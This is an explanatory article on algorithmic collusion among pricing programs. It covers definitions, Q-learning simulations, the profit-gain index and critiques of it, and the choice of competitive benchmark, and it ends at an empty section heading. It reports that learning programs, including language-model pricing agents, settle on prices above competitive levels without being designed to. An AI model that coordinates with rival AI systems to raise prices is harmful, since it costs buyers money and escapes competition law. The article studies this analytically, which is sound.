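# Defining algorithmic collusion as prices that stay above a competitive benchmark

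## What does it mean to say that pricing algorithms collude?

In economics and computer science, algorithmic collusion means that the pricing programs of rival sellers keep prices above the level that competition would produce, although nobody designed them to do so. Each program belongs to one seller and adjusts that seller's price in response to sales, profits and often the rivals' prices. The term emerged around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2015 algorithms already helped to price about a third of the roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon.

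Some researchers use "collusion" to mean a result, prices that stay above a competitive benchmark, while others use it to mean a behavior, in which sellers keep prices high by threatening to punish any seller that cuts its price. The same economics underlies both senses, and a market with two sellers is enough to explain it.

### One market, two sellers

The example here is the market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated in the best-known study of the subject. Sellers A and B offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to supply. A buyer takes A's product, takes B's, or buys nothing. With the parameter values that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, restate for this market, the share of buyers who choose A is

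q_A = e^((2 − p_A)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p_A)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_B)/0.25) + 1 ]

where p_A and p_B are the two prices. The 2 stands for the quality of each product, the 0.25 for how different the products are (a smaller number would make buyers switch more readily), and the 1 for the option of buying nothing. A's profit is (p_A − 1) × q_A, and B's follows the same pattern.

Suppose first that the sellers meet only once and choose their prices at the same moment. The formula then yields these profits:

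| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.473 | 0.118 | 0.368 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

When both sellers charge 1.473, neither can increase its profit by changing only its own price. If A alone raises its price to 1.925, it loses so many buyers that its profit falls by nearly half, and cutting its price would not raise its profit either. This is a Nash equilibrium, and 1.473 is the market's static Nash price ("static" because the sellers meet only once). Many papers call it the Bertrand-Nash price, after the nineteenth-century model of price competition. It is well above the cost of 1 because the products differ, so a seller keeps some customers even when it charges slightly more than its rival. If the products were identical and the sellers had equal costs, the static Nash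 price in the standard model would equal cost.

A single owner of both products would charge the monopoly price, 1.925, because it maximizes joint profit. Both sellers prefer it to the static Nash price, 1.473, but they cannot sustain it in a single meeting. If B charges 1.925, A's best reply is about 1.66, which brings A 62% of the buyers and a profit of 0.412 and leaves B with 0.201. B can work this out too, and the static Nash pair is the only pair of prices at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price.

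The sellers' incentives change when the same two sellers compete every day with no known last day. A strategy is then a rule that sets today's price based on past prices. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a rule he calls "punish T times". A seller following it charges the high price as long as everyone has done so, but after any price cut it charges the low price for T periods before returning to the high one. Suppose B follows this rule with a high price of 1.925 and a low price of 1.473. A gains about 0.07 by undercutting B for one day, but then earns 0.223 instead of 0.337 on each day of punishment, a loss of about 0.11 per day. A single day of punishment outweighs the gain, so A keeps its price high if it cares about tomorrow nearly as much as today. B does the same if A also follows the rule.

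We can also calculate how much a seller must care about future profit to keep charging the high price. Economists measure patience with a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, meaning that a unit of profit tomorrow is worth δ units today. Under the harshest version of the rule, the "grim trigger", one price cut brings low prices forever. Charging the high price forever is then worth 0.337/(1 − δ), while undercutting once and earning the low-price profit from then on is worth 0.412 + 0.223 × δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is worth more whenever δ exceeds roughly 0.4, which is also the threshold Calvano and colleagues report for this market. Their main simulations use a δ of 0.95.

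The general result behind this arithmetic is the folk theorem. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) gives an informal version, in which a repeated game with sufficiently patient players has equilibria with a wide range of payoffs, many of them better for everyone than the outcome of a single meeting. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Charging 1.473 every day remains an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the sellers' prices do not depend on history, because a high price today then has no effect on the rival's price tomorrow. The high price would also fail if the sellers knew which day was the last. Neither could be punished after that day, so both would undercut on it. Since they would undercut on the last day whatever happened before, the threat of punishment would not deter undercutting on the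 day before either, and so on back to the first day.

Most of the literature takes the competitive benchmark, the price that competition would produce, to be the static Nash price, which is what sellers would charge if they met only once. A price above this benchmark is called supra-competitive. Such a price may still be an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the term does not imply that the sellers are acting against their own interest.

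Sellers can arrive at high prices with or without communicating. In explicit collusion, firms deal with each other directly and agree on a price or quantity. Software can carry out such an agreement, as when a group of British online poster retailers used simple pricing algorithms to run a cartel on Amazon. In tacit collusion, according to an OECD passage quoted by Bichler and colleagues, there is no agreement, and each firm decides for itself while recognising that it and its rivals are interdependent. The worry about learning programs is that they may lead to tacit collusion. Harrington imagines two booksellers whose managers, unknown to each other, each install a learning program in the hope of better margins. Profits dip while the programs experiment, then prices climb and settle at a high level. Neither manager planned this or understands how it happened, so it is hard to address under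 a law that requires an agreement.

### How the programs learn

Most simulations of such markets use Q-learning, a method of trial and error that Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every action it can take. In the market above, Calvano and colleagues allow 15 prices and define the situation as the two prices charged in the previous period, so the table has 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. Usually the program charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row. Now and then it tries a price at random, less and less often as time goes on. After each period it revises the one cell it has just used:

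new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. If α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and a cell holds 5.00, the program earns 0.337, and the best estimate in the row it lands in is 5.20, then the cell moves to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.337 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. Learning is slow because only one cell changes at a time. At the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down. For a lone decision-maker in a stable environment, the method finds the best policy under fairly mild conditions. That guarantee no longer holds when the environment includes another program that is also learning. Some researchers study a "stateless" version, whose table has a single row. Such a program has no record of the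 rival's last price and so cannot react to it.

Regret is a yardstick for judging any learner, whatever method it uses. It measures how much more a seller would have earned by pricing differently, if the rivals' prices had been exactly what they were. External regret compares the seller's record with the best single price. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it per round, over n rounds, as

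(1/n) × [ max over p of Σ u_t(p) − Σ u_t(p_t) ]

where u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have brought in round t and p_t is the price the seller in fact charged. A learner has "no regret" if this quantity shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by, whatever the rivals do. Two sellers who charge 1.925 forever do not pass: each would have earned 0.412 a round instead of 0.337 by charging 1.66 against the rival's recorded prices. Since the calculation leaves those recorded prices untouched, it leaves out any retaliation, and a seller whose high price is perfectly sensible in the repeated game can still show regret.

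Swap regret is a stricter measure. It is found by checking, for each price the seller used, whether a different price would have earned more in the rounds where the seller used it. Suppose B alternates between 1.473 and 1.925, and A charges 1.473 when B charges 1.473 and 1.75 when B charges 1.925. A earns 0.313 a round on average. The best fixed price, about 1.59, would have earned 0.308, so A has no external regret. But A does have swap regret, because replacing every 1.75 with 1.66 would have raised its profit in those rounds from 0.402 to 0.412. When no player has swap regret, the record of play forms a correlated equilibrium of the one-off game, which is a pattern of joint play in which nobody gains by systematically replacing one action with another. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case of a correlated equilibrium. Hartline defines a seller's behaviour as competitive if its swap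 regret vanishes. This sets a standard for one seller's conduct but doesn't define collusion between several.

### Two definitions

The first definition of collusion is based on the outcome. Bichler and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" in "the broad outcome-based sense", to mean only supra-competitive prices. Elsewhere in the paper they adopt a somewhat fuller definition from Abada and colleagues, in which algorithmic collusion means persistent supra-competitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without people having designed them to. Requiring persistence excludes the occasional high price charged during an experiment, and the condition about design excludes the poster cartel, where people had arranged the result beforehand. The definition does not depend on how the programs keep the price up. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* similarly describes algorithms that may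 learn to "exhibit or even sustain" supra-competitive prices. The usage goes back at least to 2008, when the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak simulated Q-learning sellers that restricted their output, and called this collusion. Abada and colleagues defend the usage on the grounds that buyers are harmed by the high price, not by the rule or learning method that led to it.

Harrington says firms collude when they "use strategies that embody a reward-punishment scheme", which rewards a firm for keeping to the supra-competitive outcome and punishes it for departing from it. He argues that any firm can charge a high price on its own, and a regulation could bring about the same price, but a firm can't make that price profitable unless its rivals' prices are high as well. On this view, collusion is the causal link by which a firm's price today affects what its rivals charge tomorrow, and high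 prices result from that link. The link requires no intention or understanding, so a program can collude in this sense as fully as a manager can.

The scheme may take many forms, including grim trigger, "punish T times", and a short price war below cost followed by a return to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso draw two requirements from the theory of repeated games. First, the strategies must prescribe a path of prices and respond to departures from it in a way that makes departing unprofitable. Second, the threat must be credible, meaning that a seller finds it worthwhile to carry out the punishment after a departure.

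Many economists agree with Harrington about what "collusion" means. Calvano and colleagues write that collusion is "not simply a synonym of high prices" and, citing his work, that it also involves a reward-punishment scheme. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) likewise treats such schemes as what defines algorithmic collusion, and classes the high prices of stateless algorithms as "spurious collusion".

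The two definitions can be set side by side by sorting markets according to price and strategy:

| | A reward-punishment scheme is at work | No such scheme |
|---|---|---|
| **Price stays above the benchmark** | Outcome-based: collusion. Strategy-based: collusion. | Outcome-based: collusion. Strategy-based: not collusion. |
| **Price at the benchmark** | Outcome-based: not collusion. Strategy-based: not collusion, unless the low price is a passing punishment. | Outcome-based: not collusion. Strategy-based: not collusion. |

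The definitions disagree mainly about the upper right-hand cell, where prices are high without the threat of punishment, and many cases fall there. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, ran a newer kind of learning algorithm in the same type of two-seller market. In 36% of the simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the other high-price runs, a seller could have gained by deviating, though typically by only some hundredths of a percent. Both groups are collusive under the outcome-based definition, but only the first is under the strategy-based one. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) gives a clearer example, in which one seller uses a learner with no swap regret and the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution. Prices end up high even though the second seller never reacts to its rival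 and so cannot threaten it.

The exception in the lower left-hand cell matters less. Sellers in a price war may temporarily charge the static Nash price while following strategies that will bring the high price back. Under Harrington's definition, they are colluding throughout. Someone who judges collusion by outcomes would have to watch long enough to see prices recover.

To assign a market to a column, researchers have to know the sellers' strategies, and they can disagree about those even in a simulation, where they can inspect every line of code. Calvano and colleagues put their Q-learning sellers in the left-hand column. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt the same market and found the same high prices, but concluded that no working punishment scheme sustained them.

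## How is the distance from the competitive benchmark measured?

Knowing that a price lies above the competitive benchmark does not tell a researcher how far above it lies, and a difference in cents means little when one study simulates booksellers and another petrol stations. Most studies therefore report a ratio. The usual one is the profit gain, written Δ, which Calvano and colleagues used in their 2020 experiment and which Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, still call the "standard profit-based Collusion Index":

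Δ = (π̄ − π^N) / (π^M − π^N)

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller, π^N is the profit per seller at the static Nash price, and π^M is the profit per seller at the monopoly price. Δ is 0 when sellers earn the static Nash profit and 1, or 100%, when they earn the monopoly profit. Other researchers put prices in place of profits:

price index = (p̄ − p^N) / (p^M − p^N)

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the price version but also calls it Δ, so two papers that both report "Δ = 0.7" may describe quite different markets.

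### Profit and price give different readings

For the two-seller market of the previous section, *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a static Nash price of 1.4729, at which each seller earns a profit of 0.2229, and a monopoly price of 1.9250, at which each earns 0.3375. The distance from competition to monopoly is therefore 0.4521 in price and 0.1146 in profit per seller.

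Suppose both sellers charge 1.70. Each earns 0.304, so Δ = (0.304 − 0.2229)/0.1146 = 0.71. The price index is (1.70 − 1.4729)/0.4521 = 0.50. The same calculation for other common prices gives this table:

| Price charged by both sellers | Profit of each | Price index | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.505 | 0.236 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1.60 | 0.272 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
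| 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.10 | 0.315 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 2.35 | 0.223 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| 2.50 | 0.160 | 2.27 | −0.55 |

Between the two benchmarks Δ runs ahead of the price index, because profit climbs steeply near the static Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. At the static Nash price, a very small change in a seller's own price leaves its profit almost unchanged; otherwise the price would not be its best reply. So when both sellers go up by a cent, each gains from the other's increase and loses next to nothing from its own. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) derives the slope of Δ at this point as

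(N − 1) × s² / [(1 − s) × (π^M − π^N)]

where N is the number of sellers and s is the share of buyers that each seller has at the static Nash price. With two sellers the slope is about 3.67, so the first cent adds nearly 0.04 to Δ but only about 0.02 to the price index. At the monopoly price joint profit is at its peak, and the last few cents add almost nothing to Δ. A Δ of 0.9 can easily suggest that prices have gone nine-tenths of the way to monopoly, when in this market they have gone about seven-tenths.

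### The experiment behind the measure

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning programs choose among 15 equally spaced prices. The lowest, 1.43, is a little below the static Nash price, and the highest, 1.97, is a little above the monopoly price. They varied the programs' learning rate and the speed at which random experiments die out. They used 100 values of each and ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations.

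Average Δ was between 70% and 90% at every point on this grid of settings. Prices were almost always above the static Nash price and rarely as high as the monopoly price. Monopoly profit in this market is 51% above static Nash profit, so a Δ of 85% means each seller earns about 44% more than under competition. Two sellers would earn this much if both charged about 1.77, a fifth above the static Nash price.

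The sessions did not all end in the same way. For one representative combination of settings, Calvano and colleagues break the 1,000 sessions down as follows:

| How the session ended | Share of sessions | Average Δ | Sessions in which both sellers gave a best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers charge one common, constant price | 27.7% | 0.866 | 68.6% |
| Each seller's price is constant, but the two differ | 36.6% | 0.855 | 66.1% |
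| Prices repeat in a cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 0.846 | 29.4% |
| Prices repeat in a longer cycle | 11.9% | 0.793 | 2.5% |

Only about a quarter of the sessions match the textbook case of two firms holding one high price. The last column gives the share of sessions in which neither firm could have done better against the other's strategy, along the path that prices took. That share falls from about two-thirds to almost zero as the cycles lengthen, while average Δ hardly changes.

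Comparisons of Δ between markets also need care, because the competitive and monopoly profits that define the scale both vary with the market. Calvano and colleagues found that Δ fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates the benchmarks for the four-seller version of the same market. The static Nash profit is 0.0815 per seller, and the monopoly profit is 0.2011, about two and a half times as much. A Δ of 56% therefore means a profit of about 0.148, which is 82% above the competitive level, compared with 44% in the two-seller market. Although the four sellers captured a smaller part of what a monopoly could have earned, their profits rose by a larger percentage over the competitive level.

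### How long is "persistent"?

The outcome-based definition requires supra-competitive prices to persist, so a researcher has to decide when a market has settled. Calvano and colleagues treat a session as converged, and stop it, once the price each program ranks highest in each of its 225 possible situations has stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. They also stop any session that reaches a billion periods. Nearly all sessions converged, the quickest groups after about 400,000 periods and the slowest after several million. Δ describes only the profits at convergence.

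This is a demanding test of stability, but the programs' design makes it easier to pass because they try random prices less and less often. At the middle of the range of settings, after the average run of 850,000 periods, a program tried a random price only about once in 5,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the programs converge only when experimentation has nearly ended. When a price persists in these simulations, the programs have therefore largely stopped testing it against the alternatives.

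Other researchers use much shorter windows. Lee runs each market for 200 periods and calculates Δ from the last 50. Lee separately counts a run as converged if a price moved by more than half a cent in at most five of those 50 periods. Because Δ does not depend on this test, Lee can calculate it even for one market that did not converge in any of its 20 runs.

### What an average conceals

Averaging profits over a price cycle hides the cycle. Suppose both sellers in the example market charge 1.473 on odd days and the monopoly price of 1.925 on even days. Their average profit is 0.280, which gives a Δ of 0.50. Two sellers who both charge a steady 1.62 have practically the same Δ, even though their buyers never pay the monopoly price.

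Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, examines how much such averages leave out. In the simulated market, two Q-learning sellers of identical products take turns changing their prices, choosing among seven prices from 0 to 1. The monopoly price is 0.5. Siegieda ran 1,000 simulations for each of three versions of the market and recorded average prices over the last 50,000 of 500,000 periods. For the version where both sellers had the same memory, Siegieda recorded the average of the lower price and the average of the higher price. A clustering algorithm then grouped runs with similar averages.

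The runs ended in three ways. In some, both sellers settled on the monopoly price, and in others they settled on a different fixed price above the competitive level. The rest showed incomplete Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. When the two sellers had equal memories, a minority of runs ended at the monopoly price. An average price of, say, 0.42 could come from any mixture of the three outcomes. Siegieda argues that the difference matters for policy because a market stuck at the monopoly price threatens buyers differently from one that cycles around a high average.

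The number of permitted prices can also affect which of these outcomes appears. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) simulated the same kind of turn-taking market and found that the programs could settle into collusive equilibria when there were few prices. As the number of prices grew, they increasingly ended in asymmetric cycles, with prices still above the competitive level.

### Sellers who price at random score 0.50

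Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel made the most detailed critique of Δ. They argue that it measures neither collusion nor the extra profit that firms get from using the programs.

Their argument about collusion starts from the strategy-based definition. Two sellers who always charge the monopoly price, whatever the other does, have a Δ of 1 even though neither rewards or punishes the other. Either could undercut its rival without risk. Calvano and colleagues test for punishment separately from Δ, by forcing one seller to cut its price. This part of the critique does not apply under the outcome-based definition.

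A second example, more awkward for both camps, is two sellers who learn nothing and draw every price at random from the 15 that Calvano and colleagues allow. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that such sellers charge 1.6990 on average and earn 0.2799 per period. Their Δ is (0.2799 − 0.2229)/0.1146, or 0.50, which is halfway from the static Nash profit to the monopoly profit. It is this high because 13 of the 15 permitted prices lie above the static Nash price. These sellers earn supra-competitive profits without colluding, which contradicts the claim in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) that such profits are "only achievable with collusion between firms". That paper uses Δ as a direct measure of the extent of collusion.

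The same random behavior gets a very different score when the list of prices changes. Den Boer and colleagues try 15 prices that start just above cost and spread evenly around the static Nash price. Sellers choosing at random then charge the static Nash price on average but earn only 0.172, which is a Δ of −0.44. Den Boer and colleagues also widen the original list equally at both ends, to run from about 1.02 to 2.38. The average price stays at 1.699 and the price index at 0.50, but profit drops to 0.1916 and Δ to −0.27. Profit drops because the sellers now often charge prices close to cost or so high that few buyers remain.

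The programs of Calvano and colleagues ended at a Δ of about 0.85, well above the 0.50 of random pricing, so these figures do not explain away the main result. When Calvano and colleagues extended the list of prices down to just below cost, Δ fell but stayed above 0.60. When they allowed 100 prices instead of 15, it was 0.70. The list of prices therefore affects the final score considerably but does not account for all of it. The example still shows that 0 is the wrong point of comparison for programs that are still experimenting.

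Even for programs that have finished learning, a Δ of 0 is only an approximate benchmark, because the static Nash price of 1.4729 is not among the 15 permitted prices. The permitted prices on either side are 1.466, which gives a Δ of about −2%, and 1.505, which gives about 12%. Calvano and colleagues report this, and they mention it again when discussing short-sighted sellers, who have too little interest in the future to sustain collusion but still show a Δ of 16%. In this experiment, a Δ of about 10% may therefore result only from the spacing of the permitted prices.

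### Profits that arrive too late to count

The programs' stated goal is to maximize discounted profit, with a discount factor δ of 0.95. Den Boer and colleagues point out that Δ leaves discounting out, and they propose a version that puts it back:

Δ̃ = [ (1 − δ) × (expected sum of δ^(t−1) × profit in period t) − π^N ] / (π^M − π^N)

The sum starts in the first period, before the programs have learned anything, and the factor (1 − δ) converts it into an average profit per period. With δ at 0.95, profit counts half as much if it is earned about 14 periods later. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that what a seller earns after period 165 makes up less than 0.1% of its discounted total, whatever prices the two sellers charge. Calvano and colleagues measure Δ after 400,000 periods or more, when the weight on profit is at most 0.95 to the power of 400,000, a decimal with about 8,900 zeros before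 its first nonzero digit.

On average, the programs choose at random in more than 164 of the first 165 periods. The discounted version of Δ is therefore close to the score for random pricing, which is 0.50 on the original list of prices and −0.44 on the list centered on the static Nash price. Whether the programs later learn to collude makes no visible difference to it. In the 2026 journal version, *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective".

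Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They concede that if a period lasted a few minutes, learning would take several years or more, and they call the time scale an open issue. But they offer several reasons why it may matter less than it seems:

- Profits begin to rise long before the programs settle. To show this, they replace the zero of the scale with the profit of sellers who charge the static Nash price whenever they are not experimenting. The programs soon exceed this baseline as well, though only modestly at first.
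- Firms could train their programs in simulation before using them. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, to a somewhat lower level.
- In financial markets, millions of interactions can take place within days or hours.
- More advanced methods than Q-learning could learn faster.

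The argument from short periods conflicts with a δ of 0.95. A seller who discounts by 5% every five minutes values a profit one hour away at little more than half of a profit now, and no real firm is so impatient, so δ should be extremely close to 1. Den Boer and colleagues also considered values of δ closer to 1. A δ of 0.999975 would extend the relevant horizon to just over 400,000 periods, but in their simulations Δ declined as δ approached 1. It stayed between 70% and 90% on the original list of prices but fell further on the list centered on the static Nash price. In a simplified market with only two permitted prices, the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium went to zero.

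The discounting critique is a strong objection to using Δ as evidence that a firm would profit from installing such a program, since the firm would have to go through the learning phase first. It is a weaker objection to using Δ to describe the market once the programs have settled, because a buyer in period 900,000 pays the full price of 1.77 however little weight the seller gave that period at the start. Researchers still use the measure, including Meylahn, one of its critics, who with Eschenbaum checks newly proposed signs of collusion against it.

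### Prices above the monopoly price

The table of common prices shows a practical problem with Δ. At a price of 2.35, Δ is back at zero, although buyers pay 60% more than the static Nash price. Each seller's share of buyers has fallen from 47% to 17% because many buyers now choose neither product, and the higher margin only just makes up for the lost sales. At any higher common price, Δ is negative. Profit rises with the common price up to the monopoly price and then falls, so every profit level below the peak corresponds to two common prices.

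The Q-learning programs in the original experiment could hardly run into this problem, because their highest permitted price was 1.97. In Lee's four-seller market, where the static Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, the sellers are language models that may charge anything from 0 to 5. When all four sellers used OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, the average price was 2.62, the price index was 1.78 and Δ was −0.15. These markets had the highest prices in the study, although Δ alone would rank them as the most competitive. In 14 of the 20 runs, the average price was more than 0.30 above the monopoly price. In two other runs, prices drifted below cost, which also makes Δ negative.

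Switching to the price index does not solve the problem. In Lee's markets with two sellers using the OpenAI model and two using Google's Gemini, the average price was 2.06 and the price index was 1.01, as if the sellers had settled almost exactly on the monopoly price. Their Δ was only 0.35. Of the 20 runs, eight ended far above the monopoly price and four near the static Nash price, and these differences canceled out in the average. Lee therefore reports both indices, the median, and a count of runs in each of five categories, including prices far above monopoly and prices below cost. The median can differ considerably from the mean. Markets with only Gemini sellers had a mean Δ of 0.72 but a median of 0.87, because four runs had become stuck at a price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of the static Nash profit.

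### Two variants: the lowest profit and the loss of welfare

Δ averages over sellers as well as over time, so a large gain for one seller can outweigh another's loss. In the undercutting example from the previous section, A charges 1.66 and earns 0.412, while B charges 1.925 and earns 0.201. Their average profit is 0.3065, which gives a Δ of 0.73, although B would earn more under competition.

The average is harder to interpret when sellers have unequal costs. To maximize joint profit, the seller with lower costs would have to expand and the other would have to shrink, possibly until it earned less than at the static Nash price. Sellers who cannot compensate each other have little reason to agree to that. Calvano and colleagues found that Δ fell from 85% to 71% as they reduced one seller's cost from 1 to 0.25. They attribute the drop to how the sellers shared the gain, which favored the less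 efficient one, and not to a failure to coordinate.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, build their index on the worst-off firm instead. Their firms compete by choosing quantities, and the index is

Γ = [ (1 − δ) × v − u^N ] / (u^C − u^N)

where v is the lowest discounted profit of any firm, u^N is the lowest profit of any firm in the static Nash equilibrium, and u^C is the highest total profit the firms could earn together, divided by their number. A positive Γ means that even the firm with the lowest profit earns more than u^N. With unequal firms this is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, since a firm that does very well under competition could still lose out while Γ is positive. And Γ reaches 1 only if the firms earn the highest possible total and share it equally. Wang and Wu include discounting, as den Boer and colleagues want, but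 they apply it to the strategies that the firms settle on in the long run. The profits of the learning phase remain outside the index.

Another variant uses social welfare, the combined gain of buyers and sellers, instead of profit. Zai and Berry (2026), in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, define the "price of collusion" as social welfare in the static Nash equilibrium divided by social welfare under collusion. The ratio exceeds 1 if collusion reduces welfare. In the example market, moving from the static Nash price to the monopoly price raises the sellers' combined profit from 0.446 to 0.675 and cuts the buyers' gain from 0.715 to 0.327, so the ratio is 1.16.

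All four measures can be calculated for the same pairs of prices in that market:

| Prices of A and B | Price index | Profit gain Δ | Lowest-profit index Γ | Price of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 and 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| 1.66 and 1.925 | 0.71 | 0.73 | −0.19 | 1.09 |
| 1.925 and 1.925 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 2.35 and 2.35 | 1.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.13 |

Δ is nearly the same in the first two rows, but Γ changes sign. In the last row, both profit-based indices are zero and the welfare ratio is by far the highest in the table. The ratio requires more information than the other measures because it depends on what the product is worth to buyers, including those who would buy at a lower price.

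A price above the benchmark need not reduce welfare. Zai and Berry simulate wireless providers that share a band of radio spectrum, where each additional customer slows the service for everyone. Two learning providers reached supra-competitive prices, but the price of collusion, a welfare ratio, was about 0.886, which means that welfare was higher than in the static Nash equilibrium. The higher prices kept some customers away, which reduced congestion for the rest. But customers may not have gained overall, because the ratio counts the providers' extra revenue as welfare.

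## Which price counts as competitive, and how much does the choice matter?

Most of the indices in the previous section start their scale at the static Nash price. Researchers can also start it at marginal cost, at the equilibrium of a game in which sellers move in turn, or at a correlated equilibrium. In the example market, each unit costs 1, the static Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. The same price in this market can look almost competitive or closer to monopoly, depending on where the scale starts.

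Suppose both sellers charge 1.60. The table scores this price from several starting points, with monopoly always at 1:

| Where the scale starts | Price at the start | Score of 1.60, by price | Score of 1.60, by profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 1.000 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Static Nash price | 1.473 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 1.473 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Higher of two equilibria when only 15 prices are allowed | 1.505 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
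| One seller prices first and the other replies | 1.64 and 1.54 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

### Marginal cost

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. On a scale from 0 at marginal cost to 1 at monopoly, the static Nash price scores 0.51 by price and 0.66 by profit. Two sellers who compete as hard as is profitable would appear to be at least halfway to monopoly, because the scale counts the pricing power from their different products together with any collusion.

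The cost baseline is suitable when products are identical and sellers have equal costs, because the static Nash price then equals cost. It fails when costs differ, even if products are identical, because the lower-cost seller then typically charges its rival's cost or slightly less, as Bichler and colleagues note. If one seller's cost is 1 and the other's is 1.20, the competitive price is just under 1.20, which is nearly 20% above the first seller's cost. Sellers with fixed costs, such as rent, would lose money if they charged marginal cost, so a market could not stay at that price for long.

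Marginal cost is still useful for a different question, namely how much more buyers pay than the lowest price that covers the cost of each unit, whatever the reason.

### The static Nash price depends on who counts as a rival

In the example market, each seller's static Nash price satisfies

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s)

where s is the share of buyers who choose that seller, and 1 and 0.25 are the unit cost and the measure of product differences from the demand formula. With more sellers, each has a smaller share, and the static Nash price falls. Lee calculates a static Nash price of 1.331 and a monopoly price of 2.054 for four sellers. The same equations give the other rows of this table, which scores a price of 1.40 in each market:

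| Market | Static Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index of 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, one product each | 1.473 | 1.925 | −0.16 |
| Three sellers, one product each | 1.370 | 2.000 | 0.05 |
| Four sellers, one product each | 1.331 | 2.054 | 0.10 |
| Two sellers, two products each | 1.485 | 2.054 | −0.15 |

A price of 1.40 is supra-competitive with four sellers and below the competitive level with two. The last row has the same four products as the row above it, but only two companies own them. Each company now considers that a low price on one of its products takes buyers from its other product, so the benchmark rises by about 0.15. To apply the static Nash price to a real market, a researcher must therefore determine which firms compete and who owns which products, as well as estimate costs and demand.

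Adding sellers never brings the benchmark down to cost in this model, because the formula approaches 1.25 as s approaches zero. The monopoly price rises with the number of sellers, because each new seller brings another product that some buyers want. Both ends of the scale, the benchmark and the monopoly price, therefore move when the number of sellers changes.

### When there are several equilibria

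If sellers can charge any amount, the example market has only one static Nash price, 1.473. Simulations usually limit sellers to a short list of prices, which can create more equilibria. The 15-price list of Calvano and colleagues leaves out 1.473, and the closest listed prices on either side, 1.466 and 1.505, are both equilibria. If B charges 1.505, A earns 0.23628 by matching it and 0.23621 by dropping to 1.466, so A stays at 1.505. Competitive sellers in this simulation could therefore settle at either price, and the profit gain of 0.12 at the higher one is not a sign of collusion.

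*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* includes a simulation with 20 possible prices and calculates the profit gain at each equilibrium that could serve as the competitive benchmark. The highest gain was 0.043, and the researchers treated any result below that as non-collusive. This threshold avoids accusing sellers of collusion merely because they are at one equilibrium instead of another, but it cannot detect sellers who have coordinated on the higher of two equilibria.

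The effect is much larger when sellers can choose from only a few prices. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein simulates sellers of identical products with no costs, whose total sales are 1 minus the lower price. The main version allows seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one-sixth. If the two sellers set prices once, at the same time, it is an equilibrium for both to charge zero and also for both to charge one-sixth. At one-sixth, each earns 0.069, which is 56% of the 0.125 that each earns at the monopoly price of 0.5. With 25 prices, each earns only 0.020, or 16%, when both charge the lowest price above zero. With only seven prices, therefore, a profit well above zero does not establish that sellers did more than play the one-off game.

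### When sellers take turns

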